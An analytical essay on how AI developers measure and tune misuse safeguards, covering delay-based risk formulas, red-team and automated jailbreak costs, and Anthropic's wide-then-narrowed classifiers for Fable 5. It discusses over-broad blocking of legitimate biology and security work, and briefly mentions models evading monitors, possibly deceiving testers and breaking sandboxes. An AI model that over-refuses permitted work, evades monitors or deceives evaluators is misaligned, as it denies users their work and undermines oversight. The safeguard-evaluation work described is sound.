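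The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has been working towards this. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan to repeat the tests, and decide whether all this is sufficient. AISI wants outsiders to gather the evidence or at least to check it. The last step still depends on someone's judgment of what is sufficient. In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identified the need for a way to measure how well safeguards work and a 'good enough' score for a given level of risk.

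*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how much of a determined person's time the safeguards use up. Clymer and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, assume that such a person will sometimes get past the safeguards.

### Measuring the delay

Their hypothetical developer has a model that could help a *novice*, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of such a project. The staff who build the safeguards don't see the requests, because they might then train the safeguards to block those particular requests.

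A red team tries to get a protected version of the model to answer the requests. The testers can word each request however they like and can start with the easiest. A grader scores every answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's reply). For each tester, the developer gets a curve of the number of requests answered against time spent.

Account bans need a separate test, because testers whose accounts were really closed would spend much of their time opening new ones instead of looking for weaknesses. So the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A second team estimates this penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that testers can't use.

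The test also has to account for repairs to the safeguards. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against any bypass it has discovered. A tester with a working bypass could get through the whole set of requests in that time, but a real novice, who has to act on each answer, might benefit from only three a day. In the test, therefore, the developer makes repairs after three answers or 24 hours, whichever comes first.

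The testers also have to want to succeed. A tester who owns shares in the company gains from a launch, and so from failing to break the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people without such a stake, paying them well for each success, and dropping contractors who do much worse than the rest. Testing continues after launch, when testers may also search the internet for bypasses or buy them, as a malicious user might.

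### Turning delay into risk

The next step is to work out how the delay affects an attacker's chances. The table defines each symbol and gives its value in an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts a year | 10 |
| *D* | Expected damage from one successful attempt | *D* |
| *t* | Time a person spends on an attempt | 100 days |
| *f*(*t*) | Distribution of attempts over different lengths of time | Every attempt lasts 100 days |
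| *p_none*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* without the AI model | 0.1% at 100 days |
| *p_pre*(*t*) | Chance of success with the unguarded model | 0.01% for each day of work |
| *p_post*(*t*) | Chance of success with the guarded model | To be calculated |
| *r* | Number of harmful requests answered so far | Up to 100 |
| *Q* | Harmful requests a person makes per day with the unguarded model | 1 |
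| *E*(*r*) | Total time a person spends evading safeguards to get *r* answers | 4 days for each answer |

The uplift *U* from the guarded model is the risk *R* with that model minus the risk without it:

*U* = *R*(post) − *R*(none)

Each risk is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the chance of success averaged over attempts of different lengths:

*R*(post) = *aD* ∫ *p_post*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

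*R*(none) = *aD* ∫ *p_none*(*t*) *f*(*t*) *dt*

(The paper prints *p_pre* in the second of these formulas, but its own definitions call for *p_none*.)

Experts estimate most of the inputs. For *p_pre* they draw on tests of the unguarded model, which can include trials of how much it helps people. The red team supplies *E*(*r*), which in the full model is a random variable because some people find bypasses faster than others. One more equation turns it into *p_post*:

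*p_post*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p_pre*(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r*/*Q* is the time a person would need to make *r* requests of the unguarded model, and *E*(*r*) is the extra time the safeguards add. The equation means that a person who has had *r* answers has made the same progress with or without safeguards, but has taken longer with them.

In the example, a person with the unguarded model gets 100 answers in 100 days and has a 1% chance of success. With ten attempts a year, that means one success a decade, compared with one a century without the model. If evading the safeguards adds four days to each request, each answer takes five days instead of one. The person then gets only 20 answers in the 100 days, and the chance of success falls to 0.2%.

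Now suppose the developer builds a model that is five times as capable, so that each day of work with it adds 0.05% instead of 0.01%. With the same barrier, a person still gets 20 answers, but they now give a 1% chance of success. To bring that back to 0.2%, the developer must limit the person to four answers in 100 days, or one every 25 days. Evading the barrier must then take 24 days per request, six times as long as before.

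| Model and barrier | Answers in 100 days | Chance of success | Extra successes per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no safeguards | 100 | 1% | 9 |
| Original model, 4 days' delay per request | 20 | 0.2% | 1 |
| More capable model, 4 days' delay | 20 | 1% | 9 |
| More capable model, 24 days' delay | 4 | 0.2% | 1 |

The new model with the old safeguards is as dangerous as its predecessor was with none. Yet if both models fell between the same two capability thresholds, a policy based on levels would require the same minimum safeguards for each. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research institute GovAI, recommends that developers specify how safeguards should strengthen as uplift grows within a single level.

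An estimate can also show that a barrier is stronger than necessary. If the developer of the original model halved the delay to two days, a person could get 33 answers, and there would be about 2.3 extra successes per century. A developer whose limit was three extra successes per century could make that change. Measures outside the model can also reduce the delay that the barrier has to provide. A software company that fixes its flaws sooner lowers an attacker's chance of success, and a better-prepared health service lowers *D*.

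But the formula has no term for the effect on harmless users. It gives the weakest barrier that keeps the risk below the limit. To judge whether the last bit of safety is worth the harmless requests it blocks, the developer still needs something like *C*, which measures how bad it is to refuse a harmless request.

The result also depends heavily on when in a project the model's help matters. The example assumes that every answer adds the same amount. If ten answers provided all the benefit, a person could get them in 50 days, and the four-day delay would leave the chance of success at 1%. If the project needed at least 50 answers, the same delay would stop it.

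A universal jailbreak changes the calculation even more, because a person has to find it only once. Suppose it takes four days to find and then works for every request. The person can then get 96 answers in the remaining 96 days, which gives a 0.96% chance of success. That single delay barely lowers the chance, whereas a four-day delay for each request cuts it by four fifths. Patches and bans force people to search again, so they can reduce the risk more than a somewhat better classifier would.

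### If the safeguards collapse

A safeguard that works at launch may fail later, once many more people are trying to get past it. One of them might publish a universal jailbreak that anyone can use, so the developer would need to estimate how quickly it would have to respond.

Clymer and colleagues simulate this case. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and the safeguards stop working for everyone on a single day. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed of the unguarded model. In the invented example, someone 50 days into an attempt when the safeguards fail has had ten answers. They get 50 more in the remaining 50 days, so their chance of success is 0.6%, between the 0.2% of a fully guarded attempt and the 1% of an unguarded one. The risk therefore climbs gradually until everyone who began before the safeguards failed has finished.

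With the settings that Clymer and colleagues chose for illustration, the risk took three months to pass the limit. The developer in their example promises to repair the safeguards, or restrict access to the model, within one month of noticing a problem, a deadline they describe as arbitrary. The developer would therefore act in time if it noticed the problem within two months. It might not notice that soon if the people who know about a bypass keep quiet, although a secret bypass helps fewer attackers than a public one.

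The time available to reply shrinks as models improve, even when the barrier is strengthened to match. Suppose the limit in the example corresponds to a 0.5% chance of success per attempt. With the original model and its four-day barrier, attempts reach that level about 38 days after the collapse. With the more capable model and its 24-day barrier, they reach it after about six days, so a reply that takes a month would be soon enough for the first model but far too late for the second. Both started from the same residual risk of 0.2%, but the second developer depends much more on its barrier and therefore loses more when it fails.

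The case of Fable 5 gives some idea of how long a developer takes to respond when safeguards fail. After Amazon's researchers got past some of the model's cyber safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the US government, Amazon and others. By then the model had already been shut down, within days of its launch according to Quartz (2026). Cutting off access was quicker than reviewing the evidence, but it is a drastic step because every harmless user loses the model too. A developer may hesitate to take it if the evidence of danger is thin.

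### A safety case and its weakest premises

Clymer and colleagues combine the tests, the estimate and the promise to reply into a safety case, a kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind's framework already requires at some capability levels. The developer's main claim is that the model does not raise a certain class of risk above the limit. The developer supports this by arguing that the model could do so only by helping novices along one route, that the safeguards and the one-month reply keep the risk from this route below the limit, and that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

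The claim about the safeguards needs the most support. The test requests have to resemble real attackers' requests. The testers have to be more skilled than the average novice and at least as well resourced, and the safeguards in the test can't be stronger than those around the public model. The model also has to behave in the test as it does in use. A critic can challenge each of these points separately, which is harder when a company panel simply concludes that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

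However, the only evidence for several of the claims is "expert assessment". Nobody has good data on how many people a year try to cause a catastrophe, or on how long they keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and argue that an uncertain model is generally better than none. That seems right if the developer wants an accurate estimate, but one that wants to launch could reduce the estimate by 70% by assuming three attempts a year instead of ten, and few outsiders could prove that assumption wrong.

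Choosing cautious values for every input can overstate the risk. The estimate is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage, so tripling all three to be safe makes it 27 times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

The method is more reliable when a developer uses it to compare a new model with an old one. The sixfold increase in delay in the example would be the same with three attempts a year or 300, and for any value of *D*. It depends on how much more capable the new model is and on how success grows with each answer, but testers can at least investigate these. A developer could therefore learn whether a barrier has kept up with the new model's capabilities without knowing the absolute risk from either model.

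Even this comparison keeps *a* fixed, although a better model might attract attackers who would never have considered an attack without help, and a strong barrier might deter others. The formula also treats time as the only thing that AI changes, so a model that made a successful attack more destructive would look safer than it was. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their six simplifying assumptions are false, but believe that a developer can choose the numbers so that the errors overstate the risk.

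Fast attacks are a more basic problem. The argument suits projects that take weeks or months and need help throughout, like the weapons projects that ASL-3 was meant to hinder. It suits cyberattacks much less well. If a single answer is enough to break into a hospital's network, a four-day barrier delays the attacker by only four days, and the damage may be complete before anyone at the developer notices. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question. That limit was reasonable for a first attempt in 2025, but models like Astra make it a serious gap. Counting requests is also less informative when one request can set off hours of work.

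Some kinds of harm can also come about in so many ways that no set of test requests will cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that should be especially easy to get past the safeguards, such as writing a type of malicious software that closely resembles ordinary code. If the red team fails at that task, attackers will probably fail at harder ones too. The developer would need evidence for this inference, because a classifier can be strong on one subject and weak on another that looks easier to block.

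The example also covers only people acting alone with little money, whereas Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns teams with millions of dollars. And it assumes that the model isn't deceiving its testers, partly because models at the time did not seem able to do so reliably. Now that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, a developer would need a new argument for this assumption.

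No developer has published evidence that settles all of this. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the first models to launch with stronger biological safeguards, says OpenAI and especially Anthropic had decent evidence that their barriers were robust, but "not a full valid safety case".

### How much effort real barriers have taken

Developers have published more about how much effort it takes to get past their barriers than about any other input to the estimate. Some of their figures give the total hours all testers worked, while others give the time one tester took to find a particular bypass. A total can look impressive even if each tester worked only briefly.

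For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that testers spent about 4,720 hours on Anthropic's first large test, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Testers could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. None got answers to all ten questions about weapons with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and none got more than six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's. But Anthropic had invited 405 people, so the total comes to about 12 hours per invitation, which is weak evidence about what someone could do by trying for months.

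The prototype in that test also refused far more harmless requests than Anthropic's later versions did. The same study tested a more practical version, but only against automated attacks. That version refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues also recorded how long testers took to find the serious bypasses in their four systems. The table adds Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, an earlier model than Astra.

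| Barrier | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's older system, two separate classifiers | 27 hours on average per universal jailbreak | Four bypasses answered all eight test questions |
| One classifier reading both sides | 100 hours to find the universal jailbreak | One bypass answered all eight |
| Cheap classifier in front of a strong one | 33 hours on average per serious bypass | None answered all eight |
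| Probe in front of a probe and classifier together | 30 hours to find the serious bypass; 1,736 hours of testing in total | None answered all eight |
| Fable 5, all safeguards | Over 1,000 hours of testing in total | No universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, cyber safeguards | About 6 hours of expert work | One bypass worked on every malicious request tested |

Cunningham and colleagues counted a bypass as universal if it produced answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. In the invented example, 27 hours is less than four working days, and a person who found a bypass that quickly would keep nearly all of the unguarded model's help. Most novices would need longer than these testers, and outside the experiment the developer would be closing accounts and repairing weaknesses. But those other safeguards would have to cause most of the delay, and Anthropic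 has published much less about how well they work.

A test that finds nothing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the result depends on who is searching and what tools they have. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the system with a low-compute classifier in front of a strong one. Experts outside the programme did find some, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

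Anthropic's claims for Fable 5 are stronger. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, and that outside testing organisations then found none either. Quartz reports Anthropic's statement that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, without finding one.

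If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a rate of about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. A single person working eight hours a day would take about 42 days to put in 333 hours. In the example, this leaves 58 days for requests and a 0.58% chance of success, almost three times the residual risk with the four-day barrier. The thousands of further hours lower this figure, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate by how much unless it publishes the exact totals and how they were divided among testers.

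Independent tests have had more mixed results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of evaluations. The time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The experts still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

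AISI's latest published figure is for GPT-5.5. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's red team broke through the model's safeguards in about six hours. The bypass worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, including when the model worked as an agent over several steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the repair, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before the change, and AISI could not say how much longer an attacker would need after it.

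Hours of human work may soon be the wrong unit for measuring the strength of safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone has built such a tool, the next bypass may require little more than computing time, so a developer that had measured its safeguards only in hours of human work would have to measure them again.

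FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost in dollars instead. In July 2026 it ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models and calculated how much an attacker with its tools would have to spend to find a bypass that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports costs under $300 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A bypass for Grok that worked in every field tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no such bypass for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

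A price makes barriers easier to compare, and the gap between $58 and $14,000 is too large to be an artifact of the method. But $14,000 is a lower bound from one set of tools, and FAR.AI held some attacks back. It also warns that its figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expertise led to ten times as many bypasses. Even a cost of $14,000 does not put these models beyond the reach of the novice Clymer and colleagues describe, who may have almost $30,000 to spend.

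Some published measures can't be used to estimate the remaining risk. For Astra, OpenAI gives the share of test requests that the model refuses. If each new try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person would need about 12 tries on average to get an answer. Those tries might take ten minutes, or months if OpenAI closed the account after the third, but the refusal rate would be the same. Anthropic has drafted a scale for the severity of individual bypasses. GovAI's report finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them across models. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass their safeguards, how well the model performs once they have, and how many harmless requests it blocks, with a separate assessment for each form in which they offer the model.

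## The case for blocking widely at first and narrowing later

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted to release Claude Fable 5, but its classifiers could not yet separate harmless biology from dangerous biology with much precision. When it faced a similar problem in April with Claude Mythos Preview, it gave that model only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. This time it launched the model, on June 9, with safeguards it knew were too broad, and said it would narrow them later.

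Anthropic said in its launch announcement that its priority was to release the model safely and as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". A classifier that blocks nearly everything about biology mostly has to recognise the subject. Blocking only the dangerous part takes longer, because the classifier has to distinguish that part from the rest and researchers then have to check that attackers can't get around the classifier. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a narrower classifier would have delayed the model by "weeks or months" for everyone, including people who never ask it about biology.

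When the classifier blocked a biologist's request at launch, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. If the company had delayed Fable 5 instead, the biologist and everyone else would have been using Opus 4.8. Compared with a delay, blocking widely does little more than annoy the biologist, and it lets most other people use a better model.

Launching the model does add risk, because the public can't misuse an unreleased model. The safeguards therefore have to be hard to bypass as well as broad, and the early evidence on this was fairly good. According to Anthropic, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress in tests of cyberattack skills, though nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests. An outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and it complied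 with none. But the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

Anthropic could also have launched with a somewhat narrower barrier, and this alternative is harder to dismiss than a delay. The argument against it is that a developer can correct a false alarm by retraining the classifier next month, but can't take back help it has given to someone building a weapon. That is a good reason to start with a wide barrier when nobody knows quite where the danger begins, although it doesn't establish how wide the barrier should be.

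### The safety margin

Requests about computer security can be ordered from the most innocent to the most dangerous. Clearly harmless requests, such as a question about choosing a good password, are at one end. Requests with a small chance of being harmful, such as one to debug the code that checks passwords, come next. Dual-use requests, such as one to find security flaws in a program, follow. Clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of attacks on several flaws, are at the far end.

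Classifiers misjudge some requests, so a developer that sets the cut-off exactly where risky requests begin will let some of them through. Anthropic therefore also blocks a band of requests that it considers probably harmless, which it calls the *safety margin*. It used a margin with earlier models and made it much larger for Fable 5.

At launch, the cybersecurity classifiers aimed to block some requests that were probably harmless, along with all those more likely to be harmful. They covered searches for flaws that a program's owner might want to patch, as well as other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to another.

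In biology the cut-off was even closer to the harmless end. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, whereas Fable 5 diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic says it made the change because it had become more concerned about well-resourced malicious groups and because its models had become better at practical scientific tasks. For example, the model behind Fable 5 did better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do so. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

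A margin also protects against small bypasses. Suppose, using invented figures, that requests range from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most dangerous), and that real danger begins at 70. An attacker finds a trick that makes any request look 20 points safer than it is. If the developer blocks requests that appear to score 60 or more, the attacker can get answers to requests that really score just below 80, some of which are dangerous. If the cut-off is 40, the attacker can only get answers to requests below 60, none of which are dangerous.

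Anthropic classifies bypasses in a similar way. A minor bypass gets answers to requests in the margin, or sometimes to dual-use requests. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. The most serious kind is the universal jailbreak, and a wider margin does little to prevent it. Anthropic regarded all the bypasses of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor, including the one that preceded the model's suspension that month. A developer with a wide margin should expect many reports of minor bypasses, because getting an answer to a normally blocked request counts as a bypass even if the answer is harmless. Outsiders who don't know where the margin ends may not be able to tell how serious a bypass is.

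### Sending a request to a weaker model

Anthropic could afford such a wide barrier partly because its fallback lowered *C*, the cost of a false alarm in the blocking rule, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*). Suppose an outright refusal costs a harmless user 1, while an answer from a weaker model costs them only 0.2 because they still get most of what they wanted. With *H*, the harm from helping a malicious user, at 10,000, the cut-off moves from about one in 10,000 to

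*p* > 0.2 / (0.2 + 10,000), or about one in 50,000.

The cut-off falls about fivefold, so the developer can block much less suspicious requests. It can also block five times as many harmless requests for the same total loss to users. If a service with 10 million sessions a day diverts 5% of them, and nearly all are harmless, users lose about as much as they would from 100,000 refusals a day. Refusing the same sessions would make that loss five times as large. If the barrier also stops ten malicious sessions a day, it is worth having once *H* exceeds 10,000, compared with 50,000 for refusals.

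This assumes that the weaker model gives a malicious user no help. If its answer would do an average harm of *W*, diverting the request prevents only *H* − *W*, and the condition becomes

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H* − *W*)

If *W* is half of *H*, the cut-off rises from about one in 50,000 to one in 25,000. The ideal fallback is therefore good at everything except the dangerous subject. Opus 5, which has since taken over biology requests from Opus 4.8, comes closer to this because, according to Anthropic, it is less capable than Fable 5 in biology. That hardly matters to someone who wants to understand a blood test. But a biologist designing a protein may have chosen Fable 5 for the ability that Opus 5 lacks, so for them *C* could be much closer to 1 than to 0.2.

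Other details make blocking more burdensome for users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company's apps switch models automatically, tell the user, and then stay on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation. A user who switches back may trigger the classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. For customers who connect to Fable 5 through their own software, a blocked request simply stops unless they have set up a fallback. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those stopped by the biology classifier.

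*C* also rises if the main model improves while the fallback stays the same. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic measured Fable 5 at 24.7% and Opus 5 at 29.0%. On this evidence, a scientist whose request went to Opus 5 in August lost little, though some of Fable 5's score may reflect answers from a fallback. By November Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but its biology requests still went to Opus 5. A newer fallback would reduce the loss but might give attackers more help. Without its safeguards, the newer Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of September's top model.

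OpenAI had already tried another way to make false alarms less disruptive. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, it introduced *safe-completions*, a form of training that teaches a model to give a less detailed answer instead of refusing the whole request. The training rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its answer within the safety rules. If someone asks about a hazardous chemical reaction, the model might explain why the reaction is dangerous but leave out the quantities.

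A curious student then gets an answer from the strongest model without some details they probably didn't need, which may serve them better than a fallback would. But this safeguard depends on the strong model's judgement of what is safe to include. The model still contains the dangerous information, so a bypass could get it to give the missing details. With a fallback, the weaker model can't give details it doesn't have, but the classifier must first identify the request as one to divert. Developers can also combine the two methods, using a classifier to divert the most worrying requests and having the strong model give limited answers to some of the others.

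### How Anthropic narrowed the barrier

Anthropic announced its first major narrowing on August 7, 2026, just over eight weeks after the launch. Its staff had rewritten the biology classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic expected it to let through far more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and biology lessons, and to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical work. But the company continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

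Some of these subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with similar work could come from a drug company or a poisoner, and the text may give a classifier little basis for telling them apart.

Anthropic made further changes in September and November. The figures in the table come from the company, and they use different measures.

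| Release | Cybersecurity | Biology | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at launch, June | Diverted searches for flaws, attacks on them and other steps of an attack | Diverted most requests, along with most chemistry | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| Fable 5 revision, August | No change announced | Allowed far more everyday health and educational questions | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
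| Fable 5.1, September | Allowed searches for flaws; still diverted exploit writing, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs | Kept the August safeguards | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool |
| Fable 5.2, November | Still diverted exploit writing and penetration testing | Still diverted most research tasks | About 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 |

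(*Penetration testing* means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.)

The two cyber figures probably aren't directly comparable, since the first concerns Claude Code and the second comes from early tests across three products. If they were, 40% of 40% of the interventions would remain, a total fall of 84%. False alarms in cybersecurity initially increased because Anthropic added a classifier after the June suspension. Fable 5.1 brought them below the level at launch. However, Anthropic gave that model a wider safety margin because of its greater cyber abilities, and its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

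Anthropic did keep its promise to narrow the barrier. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company said in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve its safeguards over time. Anthropic then narrowed the barrier substantially three times in about five months. Its estimate of how long a more precise barrier would take was also about right, at least for everyday biology.

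### Who bears the false alarms

The system diverted under 5% of sessions. That was probably a small burden for most users, but people whose work involves biology or computer security had their sessions diverted far more often than everyone else. Suppose one session in 40 concerns professional biology or chemistry, and the system diverts 80% of those sessions and 3% of all others away from the strong model. The overall rate is only 4.9%. If the scientists stop using the system, the rate falls to 3% without any improvement in the classifier.

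Some evidence of this concentration comes from cybersecurity. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had automatically diverted his routine defensive work on responding to incidents, detecting attacks and basic forensics. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* reports that, even after the November revision, an independent evaluation found that Fable 5.2 diverted a request for a plan to make an application more secure. Le Goff also points out that the 55% fall in all blocks that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.2 doesn't show how likely any particular user's request is to get through. Neither individual cases nor an average over all sessions can establish how often defenders lose access.

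Average test scores have the same limitation. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored only 0.7 percentage points below Mythos 5.2, the same model offered to vetted users with fewer safeguards. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Someone whose work resembled the whole test would hardly notice the difference, but the few tasks behind it would matter more to a virologist.

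The argument about delay weakens for these groups as time passes. In June, a biologist using Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back. By November, other people had a much better model, while most biology research tasks still went to Opus 5. Researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, but those who didn't get in were still waiting for the more precise block whose expected arrival had justified the wide one. If it never comes, Anthropic will need to defend the wide block on its merits, because avoiding a few weeks' delay can't justify it indefinitely.

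### Deciding when to narrow

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it promised to reduce false alarms as soon as possible. It didn't set a date, a target for the false-alarm rate or a test that narrower safeguards would have to pass. That left the company free to respond to what it learned, but gave outsiders no way to tell whether it was narrowing the safeguards too slowly or too quickly.

It is also much easier for developers to learn from real traffic that a barrier is too wide than that it has become too narrow. Users complain when the model refuses them, and the system records every block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Blocks can also lose the developer business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less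 on Claude partly because of these interventions. But a malicious user who gets a useful answer has good reason not to report it, so the developer may learn of the mistake only if its monitoring finds the conversation or somebody comes to harm.

This makes it important to test for harmful requests that the barrier misses, and Anthropic's published figures provide very little information about them. Suppose the launch barrier diverted 100,000 biology requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the revised barrier diverts 15,000. Diversions would fall by 85% whether the revised barrier still caught all 100 harmful requests or only 50.

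It isn't entirely clear which requests the 85% figure counts. In August Anthropic said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. A month later it said that, after the same update, the safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both descriptions could be roughly right if almost every request diverted at launch was harmless and elementary, but Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown that would show whether that was the case.

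Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the November release's safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. That is more reassuring than a fall in blocks alone. But if "robust" means hard to bypass, a classifier could be as robust as its predecessor and still let through more harmful requests that don't try to bypass it.

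Anthropic could settle much of this by having outside experts run the old and new classifiers on the same hidden set of harmful and harmless requests. It could then publish how many of each kind each classifier blocks, separately for fields such as virology and clinical medicine, without revealing the requests. Cunningham and colleagues came close to this when they compared four systems. A similar comparison for Fable 5 would show whether its users got a better classifier in August or mostly a more permissive one.

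## The case for different safeguards for different users

A vaccine maker and an attacker may ask the same question about growing a pathogen, and no classifier can tell them apart from the wording alone. Supporters of *trusted access* therefore want developers to also check users' identity and purpose, and to apply weaker safeguards to those who pass.

### How vetting changes the cut-off

In the blocking rule, *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*), the chance *p* that a user is malicious depends partly on who is asking. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 1,000 people who ask for working attack code is malicious. Suppose also that the harm of refusing an honest user, *C*, is 1 and the harm of helping a malicious one, *H*, is 10,000. The cut-off is then about one in 10,000, and *p* is above it, so the developer should block the request.

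Now suppose the developer vets the people who ask, and its check passes 95% of the honest ones and 1% of the malicious ones. Among those who pass, the odds of malice are

(1 / 999) × (0.01 / 0.95), or about one in 95,000.

That is far below the cut-off. The developer should answer users it has checked and block those it hasn't, even when both send the same prompt.

The check has to be fairly strict for this to work. If it passed 10% of malicious people, the odds would be about one in 9,500, and the developer should still block the request. If *H* were 1,000,000, the check could pass only about one malicious person in 1,000. This is a reason to have several levels of access, with stricter checks for more dangerous help, and to keep some requests blocked for everyone.

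Vetted users also differ from strangers in how much they lose when a model refuses and in what they could do with an answer. A refusal might set a professional tester back a day. If that makes *C* ten times as large, the cut-off rises to about one in 1,000, which favours answering. But a skilled person can do more damage with the same help, so *H* may be higher too.

Trusted access can also justify stronger safeguards for the public. Once professionals have another way to get help, a developer loses less by blocking such requests in the public version. This argument doesn't hold for professionals who can't get through the vetting.

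### From Project Glasswing to one model with two barriers

Anthropic had already exempted some customers from its classifiers after vetting them by hand. It reports that it checked whether each organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well the organisation protected its information.

In April 2026, Anthropic used vetting to decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview at all. The model was so much more capable than its predecessor that Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. It gave a limited set of partners access for defensive security work through a programme called Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Nobody else had access, including people who wanted the model for harmless tasks such as working on a spreadsheet.

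In June Anthropic released its next model in two versions with the same underlying design. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the wide barrier described above, while Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards relaxed. HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, reported that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to Glasswing participants and selected biology researchers. The public could now use the stronger model for most purposes, but only vetted users could use it for the dangerous ones.

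The September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic measured Mythos 5.1 at 60.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%. The fallback probably explains much of the difference.

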